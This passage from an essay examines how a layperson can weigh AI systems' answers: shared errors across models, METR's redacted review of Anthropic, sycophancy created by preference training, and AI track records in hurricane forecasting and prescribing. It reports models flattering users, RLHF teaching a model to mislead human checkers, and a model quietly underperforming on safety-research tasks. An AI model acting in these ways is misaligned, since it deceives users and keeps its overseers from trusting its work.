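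Averaging removes the random error in each answer, but that error was small. If a model tends to answer a million when the truth is ten thousand, thirty of its answers will be scattered around a million. Thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, according to the formula for the effective number of experts. When copies read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same.

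These were fairly small models, but even when a larger model repeats an answer, that can be weak evidence that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that graduate students had collected by asking models each question 50 times. On hard science questions, when at least 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% overall. This much agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. In a small follow-up, agreement was more informative for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions, compared with 37% of all questions.

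### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies are only partly independent. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, so an error repeated on many websites can end up in all of them. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The new model can pick up the other's mistakes along with its knowledge, as followers do from Goldman's guru. *Three Ceilings* (2026) lists both as sources of shared error, along with the similar methods developers use to make models helpful and safe. It is still unclear how much each contributes.

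*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, which excludes agreement on right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

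Random choice is a weak baseline for judging agreement on wrong answers, though. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong options tempting, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

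### How often two models accept the same false claim

Capable models also make fewer mistakes, so a novice needs to know how accuracy and similarity combine. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for two assessors accepting the same false claim. If the first accepts a share $p_1$ of false claims, the second accepts a share $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

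$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the example, the two models have error rates of 10% and 5%. The rate of false agreement would be 0.5% if their errors were independent and about 2.5% if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. The maximum is 5%, which occurs if the less accurate model repeats every mistake the other one makes.

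Suppose the more accurate model accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and the other model accepts every true claim that the first accepts. The first model's acceptance of a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90/5). If the second model also accepts the claim, the combined ratio is 180 if their errors are independent and about 36 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. In the worst case, the second model also accepts every false claim that the first accepts, so its agreement adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 18.

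The formula also shows that more accurate models can share fewer errors even when their errors are more strongly correlated. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7% of them. If each accepts 2%, with a correlation of 0.6, both accept 1.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether asking models from different families, meaning separate series of models, reduces false agreement. Among 15 models from five families, choosing the second model from another family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. About half of false agreement came from the first term of the formula, which a lower correlation doesn't change. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

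The researchers got these figures from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than from written answers. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher between models from different families (8.9%) than between models from the same family (8.4%). The result may not apply exactly to chatbots, but the juror has little reason to think a different brand name guarantees independence.

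### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used written answers from nine models made by seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

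The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The groups of people who voted on AI debates came much closer to what independence predicts. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the models came from different companies.

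Unanimity was still informative. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when any of them disagreed. Learning that the panel was unanimous multiplied the odds that its answer was right by about 3.9, almost the same as the juror would get from one more independent toxicologist who is right 80% of the time.

Even the correlations between pairs of AI systems can understate how often a large panel will all be wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 newer models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. As with the toxicologists' handbook, a single shared mistake can make every member of a panel wrong at once.

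Models also make correlated errors when they forecast events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three now-old models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research.

That contrast probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasters who correctly gave every event a 70% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without making any mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

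### Asking for the opposite

The juror can catch some errors without knowing the answer. She can ask a system whether the solvent passes through skin quickly enough to harm the liver, then ask in a separate conversation whether it passes through too slowly to harm the liver. If the system answers yes to both questions, at least one answer is wrong. If two systems each answer yes to both, they have made the same error, even if she can't tell which answer is wrong.

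Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the limits of this check with 100 pairs of opposite claims. Two models both accept the false claim in ten of the pairs. In six of those, they also accept the true claim, so their contradictory answers show that something is wrong. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones.

In tests of models' yes-or-no answers, the check exposed 30% to 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, after correction for a tendency to say yes. It works worst on systems that rarely contradict themselves, because almost all of their remaining errors are consistent. Failing the check is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, but passing it is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

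The two claims also have to be real opposites. "The solvent caused the disease" and "alcohol caused the disease" could both be false, so two systems that reject both haven't contradicted themselves.

For multiple-choice questions, the juror can change the order of the options. A system that changes its answer when the options are reordered doesn't have a good reason for either answer. Ding tested 48 science questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in all three orders for only 56% of the questions.

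### Disagreement as a warning

If two systems give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, however similar their training. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that agreement between models is weak evidence that their answers are right, but disagreement is a strong reason to check them. In one of its projects, the researchers tried a second model only to save money. It disagreed with the first about a single item, which led them to find a faulty translation they had already accepted.

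The number of systems the juror asks affects how useful the warning is. In Kohli's experiment, at least one model disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Those items included about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but the majority was right on the other 430. Using only two models produces fewer false alarms but misses more mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with probes, disagreement from the second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

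Disagreement is most useful when the first system is confident and wrong, because its own uncertainty then gives no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the first model's answer was according to a second model. For example, a second model gave a low probability to the wrong answer "1942" for the year the United States entered the Second World War. Given a right and a wrong answer to general-knowledge questions, this measure identified the wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing.

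The models in that experiment were small, and most chatbot users can't see such probabilities. But Gorbett and Jana note that having the second model write its own answer, then comparing the two answers, detects errors better, though it takes more computing. The juror can do this with two browser windows. If the answers differ, she still won't know which system is right, but she will know that she shouldn't rely on either yet.

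### Human experts share mistakes too

Comparing AI systems with perfectly independent experts would be unfair, because human experts aren't fully independent either. Toxicologists, for example, read the same textbooks and learn from the same teachers. Statisticians worried about such dependence long before chatbots, and Clemen and Winkler (1986) treated it as a natural result of shared information. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) discusses Clemen and Winkler's surprising result that one more expert whose opinions correlate with the others' usually adds very little. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that professional economists' forecasts have correlated errors too.

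Kohli estimates that ten people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on tasks like the sentence pairs, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people, because whatever answer most people gave was counted as correct, even if it was a mistake.

A novice can look up where two toxicologists trained, but she may have no way to find out what two AI systems have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

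Some pairs of models seem to make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. On Spiro's forecasting questions, the correlation was 0.74 for older versions of Claude and Gemini. The measures and tasks were different, so a low correlation on one kind of question may not hold for another.

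### When agreement adds evidence

The best way to tell whether a second system's agreement adds evidence is to test both systems on similar questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. Chen concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that adding more models isn't enough. The juror can't run this test on liver disease, but a hospital choosing two systems to read X-rays could.

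The form of the question matters too. Two systems that are both wrong will often give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, but they can differ in many ways when the answer is a number. If both calculate that 3.7 milligrams of solvent pass through the skin each hour, their agreement is better evidence of a correct calculation than two yeses would be. It is weaker evidence for the absorption rate they used if both took that rate from the same paper.

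A human opinion can add something that a second AI system doesn't. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared doctors and language models on written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. But the errors of doctors and models aren't fully independent either. *The PERFORM Study* found a correlation of 0.67 between the errors of AI models and those of trainee doctors on questions about obstetrics and gynaecology, perhaps because both found the same questions hard.

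The juror could also make two systems more independent by giving them different evidence. One could work only from measurements of how fast the solvent passes through skin, and the other only from blood tests of workers who handled it with and without gloves. They might still share a misconception about solvents, like the people who all sexed chickens by their strut. But if the skin measurements were made on damaged skin, they could mislead only the first system.

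## Who vouches for an AI system, and whose interests it serves

The two toxicologists have doctorates awarded by other toxicologists. A chatbot has none, so if the juror wants somebody to vouch for it, she has to turn to the people who assess AI systems. The best-known assessors mostly study whether a model is dangerous rather than whether it is right about solvents, so they won't settle her question about skin. She also can't check their judgment, just as she can't check an examining board's.

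### Who gets to look inside

Developers know the most about their own models. They can use a model before anyone else does, and they publish reports on its abilities and risks. They also sell it, so a reader should treat a reassuring report much like a drug company's study of its own drug.

Outside evaluators see what developers agree to show them. METR, a nonprofit, has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have let it use their models for free. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. The British government set up its AI Security Institute without legal power to demand access, so the institute has tested models by agreement with their developers.

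Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team had already spent two months inside the company studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

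METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

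Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One index of benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other ways of analysing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

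Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. It also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this project. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

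The access did let METR catch something no outside reader could have. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", so the public wording understated the acceleration even though 1.97 is below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

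### Inferring something from a redacted report

Like the novice Goldman described, a reader of the November assessment has reason to think an expert has good reasons, but can't see what they are. How much she can infer from the conclusion depends on how often METR would have published it if it were false. Suppose METR would report a doubling in 70 of every 100 cases where progress had doubled, and in 20 of every 100 where it had risen by only a third. The report would then favour a doubling by 3.5 to 1. But she can't get those two numbers from the report, so she has to estimate them from what she knows about METR.

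She can find out that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. METR's favourable findings carry more weight because it sometimes publishes unfavourable ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. By Barnett's test, their surprise makes the conclusion more credible.

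Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

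An evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to be gentle, so its criticisms should count for more than its reassurances. That makes the finding about the August report fairly convincing. It is harder to know how much to trust the main estimate, because it isn't clear that Anthropic would have disliked it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. Fast progress may also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Cotra notes that, in the same week as METR's assessment, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The filing adds little support to METR's conclusion, because METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

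*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had proposed a remedy in September. It accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie. But if evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders needn't also trust their judgment on difficult questions, and can learn which evaluators are good. The November assessment falls well short of this, as METR more or less acknowledged when it said readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Where a company has a good reason to keep evidence secret, it could show the same evidence to a second evaluator from a different social circle. Readers would still depend on trust, but both evaluators would have to make the same mistake for readers to be misled.

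### What the law requires

Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and California and New York have no similar requirement. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The annual audits become compulsory on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

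According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make weapons or escaping the developer's control. Auditors then check whether the developer follows its own framework. A clean audit therefore shows that a company met its own standards, but not that those standards are good, and a vague framework is easy to follow. The developer also hires the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again.

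Even so, an audit could expose a company that promises a safety test and then skips it, and the company couldn't cancel the audits if it disliked the result. Cotra worries that detailed auditing has come too early. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk.

### What training rewards

None of these assessors would tell the juror whether a chatbot is biased about the solvent in her case. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people don't always give the most accurate answer the highest rating. This could bias a chatbot's answers, even though it might seem more impartial than either toxicologist because it has no fee to earn or career to protect.

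In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A separate model learns to predict these preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Training of this kind can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Developers usually include a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the odds that the model flatters by

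$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, this is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that used to flatter people half the time would now do it 98% of the time, even though the raters only mildly preferred flattery.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users so much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

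Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured flattery in 11 models. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than other people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a web forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Even if the models always supported writers who were in the right, their support would be only about twice as likely when the writer was right as when the writer was wrong. In experiments with about 2,400 people, those who had talked to a flattering model were surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more, so a developer that wants returning customers has little reason to reduce the flattery.

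Models also comply with requests that make no sense. For *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Shan Chen and colleagues asked models to write notes telling people to switch from a medicine to the same drug under another name, such as from Tylenol to acetaminophen. The models could match the names, yet the GPT models wrote the misleading note every time. When the researchers told them they could refuse and asked them to recall the facts first, they refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. A novice can add both instructions to a question.

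Ratings can reward convincing mistakes as well as flattery, because raters can't mark down an error they don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model on this sort of feedback, without telling it to mislead anyone, and gave people a few minutes to check its answers to questions about long texts. The training did not make the model more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right by 24 percentage points.

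### "Show how 3M is 0% at fault"

A chatbot's trained willingness to please is most useful to someone who is paid to reach a particular conclusion. In 2020, gas leaking from a worn hose caused an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, that killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued the manufacturer 3M, among others, for failing to service the factory's gas detectors properly, and 3M hired an expert witness, Jason Autenrieth.

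*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes the prompts Autenrieth gave ChatGPT. Autenrieth asked for help to "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M", and wanted it to show that the company was 0% at fault. ChatGPT wrote significant portions of the report he submitted. The homeowners' lawyers put its share at more than 80%, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The lawyers obtained the prompts and attacked the report as designed to favour his client.

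Jurors can see the problem without knowing anything about gas detectors. ChatGPT would probably have produced a defence of 3M whether the company was 0% or 50% at fault, so its arguments have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In fairness to Autenrieth, an expert could examine the evidence, decide that his client was blameless and only then ask a chatbot to write it up. His opinion would still be worth something, but the chatbot's arguments would add nothing to it. Jurors seldom get such direct evidence of how an expert reached his conclusion when he worked without AI.

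Some English judges want expert witnesses to disclose AI use without waiting for cross-examination to reveal it. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told experts at a conference in November to start doing so immediately. A working group she co-chaired had just recommended making disclosure compulsory when AI produces or informs a significant part of a report. In a family case earlier in the year, a social worker had used Microsoft Copilot for assessments of a parent and of relatives who might look after a child. The judge in that case could not give the evidence much weight.

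Smith expects the declaration to cover the expert's method and why AI was suitable for it, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. Such a declaration might not have exposed the problem in Houston. The jury learned far more from the sentence about 0% than it would have from "I used AI to help draft this report." Courts would learn more if they also required the prompts, although experts who expected this would soon write more neutral ones.

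### Why a trained bias is harder to see than a fee

The juror can find out what the factory pays its toxicologist and guess which way the money biases him. A chatbot's training involves no such payment for her to find, and it may bias the answer in a different direction for each user. If the worker's lawyer and the factory's lawyer both consult the same flattering chatbot, each may come away with a stronger case. Comparing its answers with those of other chatbots may not help, because their developers also train them on people's ratings. Goldman saw the same problem when a whole field shares a bias.

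Some trained tendencies have nothing to do with pleasing anyone. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work, without indicating this, when a task was framed as safety research. A user who saw only that version would probably conclude that the task was hard.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, hold that an AI system needn't have intentions or understand truth to be worth believing, provided its answers reliably track the truth. If so, a novice can look for things that change the system's answers but shouldn't, rather than wonder what the system is trying to do.

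The juror can also test a chatbot in a way she can't test a toxicologist, by giving it the same case twice without it remembering the first time. Murrie and colleagues needed 108 experts to measure the effect of being hired by one side, because an expert hired a second time would remember the first. The juror could describe the solvent case to a chatbot while posing as the worker's sister, then start a new conversation and pose as the factory's manager. If the answer changes, the chatbot is favouring whoever is asking. But this test only finds biases that depend on something she thinks to change, and few people would have thought to check whether a model writes worse code when the task is called safety research.

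## Track records of AI systems

An AI system can answer more questions in an afternoon than a toxicologist answers in a career, so it can build a long track record quickly. Novices can use such a record most easily when it covers outcomes anyone can observe later, such as where a hurricane comes ashore.

### Hurricanes

Most hurricane models calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model instead learned patterns from global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026). In 2025, its first season, it predicted the paths of Atlantic storms better than any other leading model. The official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The comparison used a sensible baseline, a no-skill forecast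 based on how past storms moved and how the present one is moving.

The model did well again in 2026. Up to September 6, its five-day forecasts of storms' positions beat the official ones by as much as 30%, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026). Its forecasts of storms' strength were about as accurate as the official ones. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in forecasting storms' paths in mid-October.

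James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, compiled these scores. He also co-authored the paper in which Google DeepMind presented the model, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the forecasts and the storms' positions are public, so anyone can check his scores by measuring the distances again.

The sample is smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. The 2026 season had 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). A storm that lasts a week gets 28 forecasts, one every six hours, but a model that misjudges the winds steering the storm will get most of them wrong together. The season is therefore closer to 30 separate tests than to several hundred. Beating the official forecasts two years in a row makes luck a less likely explanation.

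The comparison with human forecasters is also unusual because the forecasters can see the model's forecast before making their own. If they cared only about average error, the results would suggest relying on the model more. But they also try to avoid sudden changes in the forecast, because people are using it to decide whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the model had the smaller average error, but its predicted path swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

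### Elections, wars and interest rates

AI systems have also caught up with superforecasters, the best human forecasters of political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two in a continuing test called ForecastBench. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

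The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where a negative number means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
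| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap could easily be due to chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that the spring result was also compatible with anything from a deficit of 4.87 points to a lead of 2.37. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots. A novice still has to choose her bot carefully, because a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08.

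Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. The company has an obvious interest in doing so, but anyone can check its main objection. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating, so the AI systems are being compared with an old estimate of what people can do. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because its professionals answer the same new questions as the bots, and its result was close to a tie.

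A more worrying objection is that some of the AI systems may be copying prediction markets. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from these markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Good Judgment points out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either. A bot that repeated the price would therefore have an excellent record, and a novice could trust it as much as she trusts the market. But its agreement with the market would add no evidence, and it would have no price to repeat on a question that nobody is betting on.

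In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats it as settled that AI matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks how quickly its skill declines on other kinds. One other kind is the conditional question, such as how a party winning the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the party loses, nobody can score the forecast, just as nobody can score an answer to the juror's question about the solvent.

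### A hundred acne patients

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The system uses photographs and structured clinical information to choose from approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

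A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean 600 in all.)

Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases. If the system makes an error with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ cases without one is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 cases, this falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after $n$ cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about

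$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% level of confidence. No errors in 100 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%, and none in 500 with 0.6%. If 100,000 people then used the system, a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 errors.

Nolla Health says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the rate were exactly 96% and every disagreement counted as an error, the system would have only about a 2% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error, so a perfect first stage would be slightly suspicious. The system might have improved, but the physician might also be approving too readily, like the FBI examiners who verified a match after learning what their colleague had decided. Utah could check whether the physician is approving too readily by asking a second physician to choose treatments for some of the patients without seeing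 the system's choice.

Even then, the pilot would measure agreement with doctors rather than whether patients' skin improved. For acne cream, agreement is a reasonable substitute because doctors have plenty of experience of what works, but it can't show that the system is better than the doctors.

An earlier Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, counts each class of drug separately. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the American law firm Dinsmore, says that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class beforehand and about 10% at random afterwards. If they found no errors in those 250, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%. Separate counts take longer, but they prevent a good record with one class of drug from hiding a bad record with another.

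### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. To judge the model's track record, a novice also needs to know how many problems it tried. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given it about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

The 9% figure is relevant to a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on an open problem of her own, if her problem is similar. Someone deciding whether to believe a manuscript needs to know what share of the manuscripts are wrong. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. That is 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but a day is too short to find every mistake in them.

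It would also help to know what the model wrote about the other 3,600 or so problems. If it reported failure, its claims of success are strong evidence that it succeeded. If it wrote confident but wrong proofs that something else filtered out before publication, someone using the model without that filter should expect most of its confident proofs for such problems to be wrong.

These failures matter less for a published proof than the discarded predictions did for the stock-market newsletter, because a valid proof is still valid no matter how many other problems its author failed to solve.

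### Proofs that a computer can check

Usually, only a specialist can tell whether a proof is valid. But about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

A novice can check a proof without knowing its author's track record if someone writes the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a fairly small program, which the novice can run herself, confirms that each one does. The program would almost never accept a false theorem, whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or an AI system that is usually wrong.

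She still needs to know that the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", the computer would accept $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ as a disproof. It would also accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is divisible by 7, because no such primes exist. Someone must also check the definitions the statement uses and make sure nobody has added a convenient assumption.

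Checking the formal statement usually requires a mathematician who can read the formal language. But the statement may be a page long when the proof is hundreds of pages, so it is much easier to find several people to read the statement and compare their opinions.

A checker can't verify premises about the physical world. It could confirm that the dose of solvent in the juror's case follows from a given absorption rate, but not that the researchers measured the rate on healthy skin.

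### New versions, uneven skills and leaked questions

A novice who cannot check an AI system's answers and relies on its track record has to assume that the system she is using will perform like the one that earned the record. Human experts change slowly, but a developer can replace an AI system overnight and keep its name. The new version then inherits the old one's reputation, even though it may behave differently.

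An AI system that is updated every few months never has a long track record under one version. Google DeepMind put a newer version of its hurricane model into operation in October 2025, then increased the number of scenarios per storm from 50 to 1,000 in 2026. The meteorologist Michael Lowry says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that AI models get updates within months or even weeks, while traditional ones get them once a year at best.

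The system may still deserve its reputation. According to Lowry, all the current versions of the hurricane model did almost equally well on Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. A developer can also easily run a new version on old questions and check whether any answers have got worse. But if Nolla Health updated its system after the 500th patient, the 0.6% limit would apply to the old version, which nobody was using any more.

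An AI system can also be good at one task and bad at a related one, which people don't expect because human abilities often go together. A human forecaster who can predict a storm's path probably knows something about how strong it will be. According to Local 10, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths about as well as Google DeepMind's in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than assuming a typical storm. The centre introduced a correction in August 2026.

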